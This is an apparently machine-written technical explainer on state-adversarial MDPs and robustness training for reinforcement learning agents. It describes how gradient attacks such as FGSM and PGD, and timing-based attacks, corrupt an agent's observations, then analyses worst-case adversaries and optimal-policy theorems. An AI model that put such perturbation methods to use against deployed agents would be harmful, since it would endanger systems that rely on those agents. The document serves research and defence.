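# State-adversarial (SA-MDP) robustness training for reinforcement learning

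## Reinforcement learning agents and corrupted observations

State-adversarial training teaches reinforcement learning agents not to take bad actions because of small errors in their observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, along with a mathematical model called the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary alters the agent's observation but not the world itself. Their opening example is a car that plans its route from GPS readings. A wrong reading does not move the car, but it may cause the planner to steer into a wall. Such errors can come from a noisy sensor or from someone who chooses them to cause harm. The method prepares the agent for the worst error within a fixed limit, so it covers both kinds of error within that limit.

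In practice, SA-MDP training adds a penalty to existing learning algorithms, mainly DQN, PPO and DDPG.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment returns a reward *r* (one number) and moves to a new state *s′*. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a rule for the rewards, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

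A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action and then draws one at random. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

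The value V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state *s* and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q-values in *s*, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. In the Atari game Pong, when the ball is heading for the top of the screen, Q is high for "paddle up" and low for "paddle down".

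### DQN, PPO and DDPG

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) for games with a short list of legal moves. The network takes the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and outputs an estimate of Q for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves during training. It stores the observation, action, reward and next observation from each step in a replay memory. Training draws records from that memory at random and moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the network's own discounted estimate of the value of the best next action.

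Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a stochastic policy directly. In the simulated robot experiments in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over actions, such as how hard to drive each joint, and the agent samples its action from it. A learned estimate of V helps to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and training makes the better ones more probable. PPO clips the training objective so that once an action's probability has risen or fallen by about 20% relative to the old policy, moving it further in the favorable direction no longer improves the objective. The agent then collects new data with the updated policy.

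Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) also handles continuous actions. DQN does not suit them, because picking the largest Q-value requires a list of actions to compare. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that even three settings for each of seven joints give 2,187 combinations. DDPG uses two networks. The actor outputs a single action for each observation, and the critic estimates Q for an observation and an action together. Training shifts the actor toward actions with higher Q estimates. The agent adds random noise to the actor's output only while exploring. Lillicrap and colleagues make the common simplifying assumption that the observation is the state, which fails when a sensor is corrupted.

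### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong output. The research began with image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers usually limit the alteration by letting each coordinate, such as a pixel or a sensor reading, change by at most epsilon (ε). This is an ℓ∞ (l-infinity) bound, because the ℓ∞ norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries. The bound doesn't limit how many coordinates may change, and an attacker normally changes all of them.

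An attacker's freedom to choose how each coordinate changes explains much of the danger. The DQN input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 coordinates. Suppose the output were a weighted sum of them, with all weights of the same size *w*. An attacker who nudges each coordinate by 0.001 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by about 28*w*. Nudges with random signs would mostly cancel, typically changing the output by about 0.17*w*, which is 168 times smaller. Real networks are not linear, but Huang, Papernot and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that they often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions.

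The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), applies this reasoning in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then shifts every pixel by the full ε in that direction. One classifier in the paper misclassified 89.4% of such images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A game-playing policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the agent's highest-ranked action as the label and changed the input to make that action less likely. For DQN, they first converted the Q-values into probabilities, because simply choosing the largest value gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

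FGSM is fast but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result so that no pixel changes by more than ε. This multi-step attack is more effective than FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) identifies it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an old optimization method, and treats FGSM as its one-step case. Both FGSM and PGD search for the allowed input with the highest loss, but neither is certain to find it.

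These attacks need the network's weights (white-box access). A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, can for example train a substitute agent on the same game and compute alterations against it that may also fool the target.

### Measuring how far a policy moves

Altering an observation changes the policy's action probabilities, and the rest of the theory requires a measure of how much. Suppose a policy moves the paddle up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1 on a clean Pong frame, but up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4 on an altered frame.

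The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a DQN agent, which puts all its probability on one action, the distance is either 0 (same action) or 1 (different action).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the first distribution:

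0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

KL divergence is also zero for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit and depends on the order of the two distributions. Starting from the altered frame instead gives about 0.31. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, whereas KL has a simple formula for Gaussian policies, so Zhang and colleagues bound total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. Here that bound is √(0.23/2) ≈ 0.34, a little above the true 0.3. Training that keeps KL small therefore also keeps total variation small.

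### The attacks of 2017

Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on agents trained to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). The agents used three algorithms: DQN, TRPO (the predecessor of PPO) and A3C, which trains a policy and a value estimate with many parallel workers. The researchers attacked only agents that had learned the game well. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN the most. Black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones, and the least when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but even those lowered the score significantly in most games.

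A change of 0.001 disappears when a computer stores the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image, as Huang and colleagues point out, because neighboring brightness levels in that format are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. The experiment is still strong evidence that the networks are fragile, but an attacker who could only tamper with stored 8-bit frames would need to make a larger change.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) tested attacks on an A3C agent, using only Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while FGSM succeeded at far lower levels. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, did little. Altering a similar number (about 120) only when the agent's value estimate was high, which in Pong means that it was close to scoring, was very effective. Timing matters because an agent's wrong move may have no effect at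 one moment and lose the point at another, whereas a classifier's mistakes all count alike.

### Training on attacked frames

Adversarial training, already used to defend classifiers, was a natural defense to try. It alters the training data with attacks and trains the network on the result. Kos and Song let their trained Pong agent continue learning while they altered every frame with either random noise or FGSM. Afterwards it withstood some FGSM attacks, including some larger than those in its training, though they called the results preliminary. But when they mapped the actions the network chose for altered versions of a single frame, they found a patchwork in which tiny changes to the frame changed the action. Retraining seemed to fragment the patchwork further. This was only one frame, but it suggests that the agent had learned to handle particular alterations while its policy remained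 as sensitive to small changes as before.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, made the more systematic attempt. They took DQN agents near the end of training on Pong and Breakout and began altering each incoming frame with probability *p*, using FGSM with ε = 0.004. At *p* = 0.2 and 0.4, scores fell and then recovered, and the agents played clean games almost as well as before. At *p* = 0.8 and 1.0, the agents did not recover during the experiment.

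When every frame was under attack, the agents from attacked training did better than the ordinary ones, but the improvement on Pong was modest. Zhang and colleagues report that the score rose from −21 to −5. A Pong score is points won minus points lost in a game to 21, so −21 is the worst possible result and −5 is still a loss. Even this gain held only against a weak one-step attack. When Zhang and colleagues retested the method in 2020 against ten-step PGD, it gave no protection on Pong. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) similarly concludes that the early defenses showed some robustness but did not guarantee that a policy under attack would perform better.

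The method helps classifiers but did so little here largely because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. A classifier learns from a fixed collection of images, so altering one picture changes neither its label nor which picture comes next. An agent's next observation depends on what it has just done. Mnih and colleagues illustrate this without any attacker: if the network currently favors moving left, its training data will come mostly from the left side of the screen, and if it switches to the right, so will the data. An attack during training exploits this dependence. The altered frame causes a bad move that loses the point, and the agent then learns from a record of lost points, with few examples of the good play it is supposed to keep up.

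A shortage of successful play would explain why Behzadan and Munir's agents took time to recover at *p* = 0.2 and failed at *p* = 0.8. The two researchers suggest instead that recovery starts once the replay memory holds a "critical mass" of attacked frames. That may explain the delay at *p* = 0.2, but it fits the failure at *p* = 0.8 less well, because the memory fills with attacked frames much faster there.

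The lack of labels causes a second difficulty. DQN's training target includes the network's own estimate for the next observation, so an attack on that observation also introduces error into the target. The altered observations in the replay memory are also outdated, because the attacker computed each one against an earlier version of the network, and the current version may have different weaknesses.

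In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that the main weakness in the Atari games is probably that the network misreads the image, for example by misjudging the ball's position. If so, directly limiting how much the network's output can change between neighboring observations is more effective than filling the memory with attacked frames and relying on the rewards to correct the errors.

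## The state-adversarial Markov decision process

An SA-MDP adds one element, B, to an ordinary MDP, giving the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R(s, a, s′) the reward, p(s′|s, a) the transition probability and γ the discount factor. B gives each state *s* a perturbation set B(s), which contains the observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is *s*.

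The adversary is a function ν (the Greek letter nu) that picks one observation from this set, so ν(s) always lies in B(s). A time step runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state *s*.
2. The adversary shows the agent ν(s).
3. The agent draws an action *a* from π(·|ν(s)), the probabilities that its policy assigns to actions for that observation.
4. The environment moves to *s′* with probability p(s′|s, a) and returns the reward R(s, a, s′).

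The false observation affects only the third step.

Suppose the car with the faulty GPS is approaching a wall and should park 1 meter from it. It can be 3, 2 or 1 meters away. Its policy is to drive one meter forward when the GPS reads 3 or 2, and to stay put when the GPS reads 1. Each step parked at 1 meter earns a reward of 1, hitting the wall earns -10 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. The GPS can be wrong by up to one meter, so B(3) = {2, 3}, B(2) = {1, 2, 3} and B(1) = {1, 2}. If the car is at 1 meter and the adversary shows 2, the car drives into the wall.

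The definition leaves the choice of B(s) to the user. Zhang and colleagues point out that some limit is necessary, since the problem can become trivial if the adversary may show the agent anything. For example, the adversary could show the same picture at every step, giving the agent no information about the state. For images and sensor readings, B(s) is usually the ℓ∞ set from the previous section, which contains all observations within epsilon of *s* in every coordinate. This set may not describe real errors well.

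### What the adversary may not do

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary is stationary, deterministic and Markovian.

A stationary adversary applies the same rule at every step, so the car at 2 meters gets the same reading on the hundredth step as on the first. This excludes an attacker who waits until late in the episode to attack or who improves the attack as the episode goes on. It also excludes Kos and Song's schedule of altering every tenth frame, because that schedule depends on the frame count, not the frames' content.

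A deterministic adversary does not choose observations at random, which strictly speaking excludes random sensor noise. This restriction does not weaken a worst-case analysis, because an adversary that chooses at random among several observations does no more damage on average than one that always shows the most damaging of them.

A Markovian adversary can use only the current state, not earlier states, readings or agent actions. The model therefore excludes an attacker who makes the GPS drift slowly away from the truth so that each reading looks consistent with the last.

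Gradient attacks such as FGSM satisfy all three conditions. The network's weights do not change at test time, so the same input always leads to the same alteration.

The ban on memory does not change the worst case when the agent has no memory either, but it matters once the agent can remember. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) describes an environment in which two states call for opposite actions and the adversary can make either look like the other. A third state, which the adversary cannot disguise, always leads to the first. An agent that remembers seeing the third state knows it is now in the first, whatever it observes, while a memoryless agent can be fooled.

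They also computed values for a short, 12-decision version of the Atari game Freeway. The agent's value was about 0.86 with no adversary, 0.76 when neither side had memory and 0.82 when both did. But in a two-step game they constructed, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0.

### How the model differs from its neighbors

Several older models also describe an agent that faces uncertainty or an opponent, and "robust reinforcement learning" can refer to any of them. The table uses the parked car example to distinguish them. In each row, the car starts 1 meter from the wall, where its policy is to stay put, but it still hits the wall.

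| Model | GPS reading | Why the car hits the wall |
|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | 2 m, chosen by an adversary | The policy drives forward |
| Partially observable MDP (POMDP) | 2 m, an error with a fixed probability | The policy drives forward |
| Robust MDP | 1 m (correct) | The car tries to stay put, but the road is as slippery as the model allows and it slides |
| Two-player Markov game | 1 m (correct) | The car stays put and another driver pushes it |
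| Action-adversarial MDP | 1 m (correct) | The policy chooses to stay put, and an adversary changes the command to "creep forward" |

The POMDP is the closest of these. It also gives the agent unreliable observations, but their probabilities are part of the problem and are the same for every policy. A GPS that is wrong in one reading out of ten stays wrong that often whatever the car does, so a designer can weigh the rare crash against the usual success. In an SA-MDP the errors depend on the policy, because the adversary gives its false reading where this particular car will do itself the most harm. If the designer changes the policy, the adversary may change its readings too.

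In a robust MDP, the environment picks the worst transition probabilities from a given set, and the agent sees the true state. Zhang and colleagues consider this model better suited to changes in physical parameters, such as a robot's mass. In a two-player Markov game, both players see the true state, and the opponent's moves can change it.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the action-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary adds a disturbance δ to the agent's action. No coordinate of δ can be larger than epsilon, so the altered action stays close to the intended one. A false observation has no such limit on its effect, because a small change in the reading can switch the policy to a completely different action. However, it can only produce actions that the policy would take somewhere in B(s). A car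 that ignores its GPS and always stays put is immune to false readings, but a disturbance of its actions can still push it into the wall.

### The value of a policy under a given adversary

Let V(s; π, ν) be the expected return from the true state *s* when the agent follows π and the adversary follows ν. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues gives its Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can come next:

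V(s; π, ν) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′; π, ν)]

The first sum averages over the agent's actions, and the second over the next states. The only difference from the ordinary MDP equation is that π takes ν(s) as input instead of *s*.

The proof is that, with both functions fixed, the agent and the adversary together form a single rule that turns the true state into action probabilities. That rule is an ordinary policy in the ordinary MDP, so the standard equation applies to it.

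With γ = 0.9 and an accurate GPS, the car's value at 1 meter is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At 2 meters it is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and at 3 meters it is 8.1. If the adversary shows the true reading at 3 and 2 meters but shows 2 when the car is at 1, the car drives up as before and then hits the wall. The values at 3, 2 and 1 meters become −8.1, −9 and −10.

### Finding the optimal adversary

Is there a worse adversary than this one? Let W(s) be the lowest value that any adversary can impose on the fixed policy π from state *s*:

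W(s) = min over ν of V(s; π, ν)

The car's adversary has two choices at 3 meters, three at 2 meters and two at 1 meter, which makes 12 possible adversaries. Trying all 12 is feasible, but each additional state multiplies the number. Zhang and colleagues avoid this search by proving, in Lemma 1, that the adversary faces an ordinary MDP of its own, with the agent as part of its environment.

This second MDP has the same states as the original. The adversary's actions are the observations that it can show. When it shows ŝ in state *s*, the agent responds according to π, and the environment responds to the agent. Because π is fixed, the adversary can treat the two responses as one, and the probability of arriving in *s′* is

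p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. One detail needs care here. Several of the agent's actions may lead from *s* to the same *s′* with different rewards, while a reward in the new MDP may depend only on *s*, ŝ and *s′*. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the expected reward, which weights each action by how likely it is, given that the environment did move from *s* to *s′*:

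R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′) / Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

The adversary must also keep to B(s), but in the new MDP it can choose any state as the observation. If it chooses one outside B(s), it receives a constant reward C, set low enough that doing so is never worthwhile. In the car example, the agent's rewards run from −10 to 1. An adversary that stays within B(s) loses at most 1 per step, or 10 in total after discounting. One that leaves B(s) once receives C and could then gain at most 10 on every later step, or 90 in total after discounting. Any C below −100 therefore makes leaving B(s) worse than staying within it. In general, C must be less than (γR_min − R_max)/(1 − γ), where R_min and R_max are the agent's smallest and largest rewards.

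The standard theory of MDPs now applies to the adversary. Under the usual conditions (finite sets of states and actions are enough), there is a stationary, deterministic and Markovian adversary that is the worst possible from every starting state. An attacker who could remember, randomize or change tactics would therefore do no more damage to a fixed policy without memory, so the assumption about the adversary loses no generality in this case.

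The adversary's optimal value in each state is −W(s). *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) proves a version of this result in which a penalty replaces the hard limit set by B(s). The paper uses it to derive the adversary from the agent's value estimates, so the adversary doesn't have to be trained separately.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues applied Lemma 1 to an agent on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The agent used an exact table of values instead of a neural network, and it reached the target when there was no interference. The adversary could report any cell directly above, below, left or right of the true one. Solving the adversary's MDP produced false readings that repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. The paper gives the agent's reward as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total,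 since with γ = 0.9 a loss of 1 per step adds up to only −10. Because there was no neural network to introduce errors, the failure came from the policy itself, which was optimal only when the agent observed its true position.

The lemma requires a fixed policy but no knowledge of the policy's inner workings. An attacker can run the agent as a black box and train against it with any reinforcement learning algorithm, as the neural attackers discussed later in the report do.

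The problem is harder when the adversary is fixed and the agent chooses its policy. Zhang and colleagues show in the same paper that the agent then faces a POMDP, with ν giving the observation probabilities. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on past observations. On the grid, a POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. That result is for one adversary, and a new one could adapt to the controller.

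### The min-form Bellman equation

In any MDP, the optimal value of a state is the best achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. For the adversary's MDP this gives

−W(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σₛ′ p̂(s′|s, ŝ) [R̂(s, ŝ, s′) − γW(s′)]

The denominator of R̂ is exactly p̂(s′|s, ŝ), so the two cancel and leave the agent's rewards with a minus sign. Multiplying both sides by −1 turns the maximum into a minimum:

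W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)]

At each state, the optimal adversary shows the observation that gives the agent the worst combination of immediate reward and future value. The action-adversarial model of Nie and colleagues yields an equation of the same type, but minimizes over the disturbance δ.

When the policy is deterministic, the minimum can be taken over actions instead of observations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) presents this version and credits it to Liang and colleagues. The adversary induces the action with the lowest worst-case action value among those the policy would take for some observation in B(s). At 1 meter from the wall, it can induce either "stay" or "forward". At 3 meters, both allowed readings lead to "forward", so the adversary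 has no influence.

W appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation does not give its value directly. Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues gives a way to compute it. The right-hand side defines an operator that turns any guess for the values of all states into a new guess. This operator is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together.

To see why, suppose two guesses differ by at most *d* in any state. For any fixed observation ŝ in B(s), the right-hand side has the same rewards and probabilities under both guesses, so the results differ only through the discounted future values, by at most γd. The observation that gives the lowest result under one guess gives a result at most γd higher under the other, so the other guess's minimum is also at most γd higher. This holds in both directions, so one application of the operator shrinks the largest difference from *d*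 to at most γd.

Since γ is less than 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem implies that the equation has only one solution, W, and that repeated application converges to it from any initial guess. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower when the discount factor is closer to 1. Reducing an initial error to 1% of its size takes at most 44 rounds with γ = 0.9, and 459 with γ = 0.99.

### Evaluating a policy step by step

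The policy-evaluation algorithm of Zhang and colleagues starts with a value of 0 for every state and sweeps through the states repeatedly. In each state, it computes the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state for every observation in B(s), and keeps the lowest result as the state's new value. It stops when a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold.

For the car, with the states taken in the order 3, 2, 1 and each new value used at once, the sweeps give:

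| Sweep | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −9 | −10 | 9 |
| 3 | −8.1 | −9 | −10 | 8.1 |
| 4 | −8.1 | −9 | −10 | 0 |

In the first sweep, the algorithm finds that showing 2 at 1 meter leads to the crash. In the second, it compares the options at 2 meters. A reading of 1 would make the car stop, for a value of 0.9 × 0 = 0, while the true reading would send it on to 1 meter, for a value of 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The third sweep carries the result back to 3 meters.

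The adversary described earlier was therefore already the worst possible. At 2 meters, it does best by showing the true distance. An attacker who changed the car's action at every opportunity would show 1 meter there, and the car would stop safely short of the wall. An attacker who considers only the current step can therefore change the agent's action without lowering its return.

Exact evaluation of this kind works only for small problems. It requires the transition probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent usually does not have, and it checks every observation in B(s). The DQN input has 28,224 pixel values. Even if each pixel could only stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, B(s) would contain 3^28,224 images, a number with more than 13,000 digits. For agents of that size, researchers have to approximate the minimum. Running an attack gives only an upper limit on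 W, since a better adversary might push the return lower.

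## Why there may be no best policy

Once the adversary can adapt to any policy, a designer has to find the policy that does best against the adversary that hurts it most. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy has the highest value in every state. Zhang and colleagues define optimality for SA-MDPs in the same way, calling a policy optimal if its worst-case value W(s) is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. They prove with a small example that an SA-MDP may have no such policy.

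### Three states and two actions

The example has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, and S3 back to S1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving from S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states, whatever the true state is, so B(s) contains all three.

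Zhang and colleagues call staying "action 1" and moving "action 2". Three of the six transitions in their appendix contradict the rewards and values printed there. For example, action 1 leads from S2 to S3 in the transition list, but the reward list includes a reward for using it to stay in S2. The rules above reproduce the printed values.

Without an adversary, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 100 in every state. An adversary can reduce that to 0. In S1 it shows the agent S2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In S2 and S3 it shows the agent S1, so the agent moves when it should stay.

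In every state, one of the two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, so an agent that ignores its observations and flips a fair coin averages 0.5 per step, for a value of 50. The adversary has no influence because the agent behaves the same way whatever it sees.

False observations also have no effect on an agent that always stays. It earns 0 from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3. An agent that always moves goes around the cycle and earns 1 on every third step. Its value from S1 is 1 + γ³ + γ⁶ + … = 1/(1 − γ³) ≈ 33.7. The first reward comes one step later from S3, which gives a value of 33.3, and two steps later from S2, which gives 33.0.

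The coin flip is not the best that a random policy can do. If the agent stays with probability 0.9 whatever it sees, its values satisfy

V(S1) = 0.9 × 0.99 V(S1) + 0.1 × [1 + 0.99 V(S2)]

V(S2) = 0.9 × [1 + 0.99 V(S2)] + 0.1 × 0.99 V(S3)

V(S3) = 0.9 × [1 + 0.99 V(S3)] + 0.1 × 0.99 V(S1)

The solution is about 60.7, 65.9 and 63.4, which beats the coin flip from every state.

| Policy | Worst-case value from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
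|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

### Deterministic policies are not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that some SA-MDPs have a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy can match in every state. They do this by comparing the coin-flip policy with all eight deterministic policies in the example.

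Six of the eight deterministic policies stay after some observations and move after others. The adversary can therefore trigger either action in any state, so these policies earn 0 from every state. "Always move" is worse than the coin flip from every state, and "always stay" is worse from S1. So none of the eight does at least as well as the coin flip from all three states. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, where every stochastic policy has a deterministic one that is at least as good from every state.

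Under the theorem, a deterministic policy can still be better from some states. "Always stay" earns twice as much as the coin flip from S2 and S3. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three states, "always stay" averages 66.7, compared with 50 for the coin flip and 63.3 for staying with probability 0.9. But if the agent always starts in S1, where the best deterministic policy earns only 33.7, randomness is an advantage.

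### No policy is best in every state

By Theorem 4, an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy, even when stochastic policies are allowed. The theorem covers stationary, memoryless policies, which use only the current observation.

The proof uses the same example. An optimal policy would have to match "always stay" and earn 100 from S2 and S3. That requires a reward at every step, so it must stay with certainty when it sees S2 or S3. It must also stay with certainty when it sees S1, because otherwise the adversary would show S1 in the other two states and sometimes make the agent move. Only "always stay" meets these conditions, but it earns 0 from S1, where the coin flip earns 50. So no policy is best in all three states.

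In this example, we only need to compare policies that stay with the same probability in every state. The adversary can make any policy behave this way by showing S1 at every step, so a policy that reacts to its observations cannot have a higher worst-case value than one that always uses its probability for S1. The best probability of staying is about 0.9 when starting from S1 and 1 when starting from S2 or S3. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 19 to the value from S2 but lowers the value from S1 by 18.

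The usual way of building an optimal policy fails here because it chooses an action for each state separately. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a Bellman equation that takes the agent's maximum and the adversary's minimum separately in each state has exactly one solution. In the three-state example, that solution gives every state a value of 100. The maximizing policy for S1 is to move whatever the observation, while for S2 and S3 it is to stay whatever the observation. An agent that cannot tell the states apart cannot follow both rules, so no memoryless policy attains these values.

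### Best for a given start

A best policy can exist under a less demanding definition. Suppose the designer knows how likely each starting state is and wants the highest average of W(s) under those probabilities. If there are finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy achieves that maximum.

For any one adversary, the average return changes continuously with the policy's action probabilities. There are only finitely many deterministic adversaries, so the lowest return across them also changes continuously. The possible action probabilities form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set has a maximum, so some policy makes this lowest return as high as possible. That policy may be stochastic, and the proof doesn't include an efficient way to find it.

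Han and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several agents that share a reward, where each agent has its own adversary. They show that such a team may have no joint policy that is best in every state. It may also have no Nash equilibrium that holds from every state, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent or adversary could gain by changing only its own strategy. They therefore propose maximizing the worst-case expected state value, which is the average over starting states described above. Their existence proof assumes finite sets of states and actions.

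Under this objective, the best policy depends on the starting probabilities and may perform poorly from an unlikely starting state. In the three-state example with equal probabilities, the best stationary policy is "always stay", which earns nothing from S1. A designer who cannot accept that could instead maximize the value from the worst starting state. Staying with probability of about 0.9 is then best, and gives a value of at least 60.7 from any starting state.

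### What memory can add

All these results concern agents without memory. An agent with memory that knows it starts in S1 needs no observations. It can move once and then stay forever, earning 100, the maximum possible without an adversary. It only has to remember whether it has already moved, which the adversary cannot alter. The best memoryless policy earns 60.7 from the same start.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue for memory using the grid example, in which false position reports defeated an agent that used an exact table of values. They call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, not a result of how a network approximates it. Memory helps in the grid because an agent that remembers where it was and which way it moved can often rule out some of the cells that fit the report, whereas a memoryless agent has to treat the same report the same way every time.

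The controller with eight memory states that copes with this grid faced only one fixed adversary, and the three-state example shows that such a success may not carry over to other adversaries. In that example, the adversary that defeats the ordinary optimal policy shows S2 when the state is S1, and S1 when it is S2 or S3. An agent that knows this can move when it sees S2 and stay when it sees S1, which earns 100 from every state without any memory. But if the adversary then reports S1 and S2 truthfully and shows S3 as S2, the agent earns 0 again. Han and colleagues point out more generally that if a fixed adversary gives each state a distinct false label, the agents lose no information and the problem becomes an ordinary one.

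Finding the best policy with memory is hard even against one fixed adversary. Zhang and colleagues note that exact POMDP solvers can handle only environments much smaller than those in modern deep reinforcement learning. They instead used PPO to train LSTMs, neural networks that carry information from one step to the next. Kaplowitz and colleagues study the case in which the agent and the adversary both have memory and adapt. They present what they call the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria in this setting, where neither side can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy.

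### Must an optimal policy use memory or randomness?

Some later papers overstate the theorems. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) models conversations with a language model as SA-MDPs. It summarizes Zhang and colleagues' results by saying that optimal policies "must be history-dependent or randomized".

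Theorems 3 and 4 show only that some SA-MDPs have no optimal policy of the simpler kinds. Others do have one. If B(s) contains only the true state, for example, the SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP and a deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal.

Even the three-state example does not support "must" once the designer fixes the starting probabilities. If all three starts are equally likely and the adversary shows S1 at every step, the agent learns nothing about where it started, because Zhang and colleagues' definition of an agent's history includes its observations and actions but not its rewards. Three copies of the agent that start in different states and carry out the same sequence of actions will always occupy different states, since staying keeps them apart and moving shifts them all one place around the cycle. Whenever they stay, two of them earn 1, and whenever they move, only one does.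 Their values therefore add up to at most 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, so the average is at most 66.7. "Always stay" reaches this limit without memory or randomness.

Even with memory, no policy is best in every state. Moving once and then staying earns 100 from S1, while "always stay" earns 100 from S2 and S3. A policy that matched both would need values adding up to 300, which the same limit rules out. If the agent could see its rewards, the problem would nearly disappear. It could stay once and then move only if the reward was 0, which would show that it was in S1. This policy would earn 99 from S1 and 100 from each of the other two states.

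Liu and colleagues also conclude that static guardrails cannot guarantee robustness. This doesn't follow from the theorems either, because they are about which policy is best, not whether a policy has a guarantee. The coin-flip policy, for example, is static and guarantees 50 from every state.

### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

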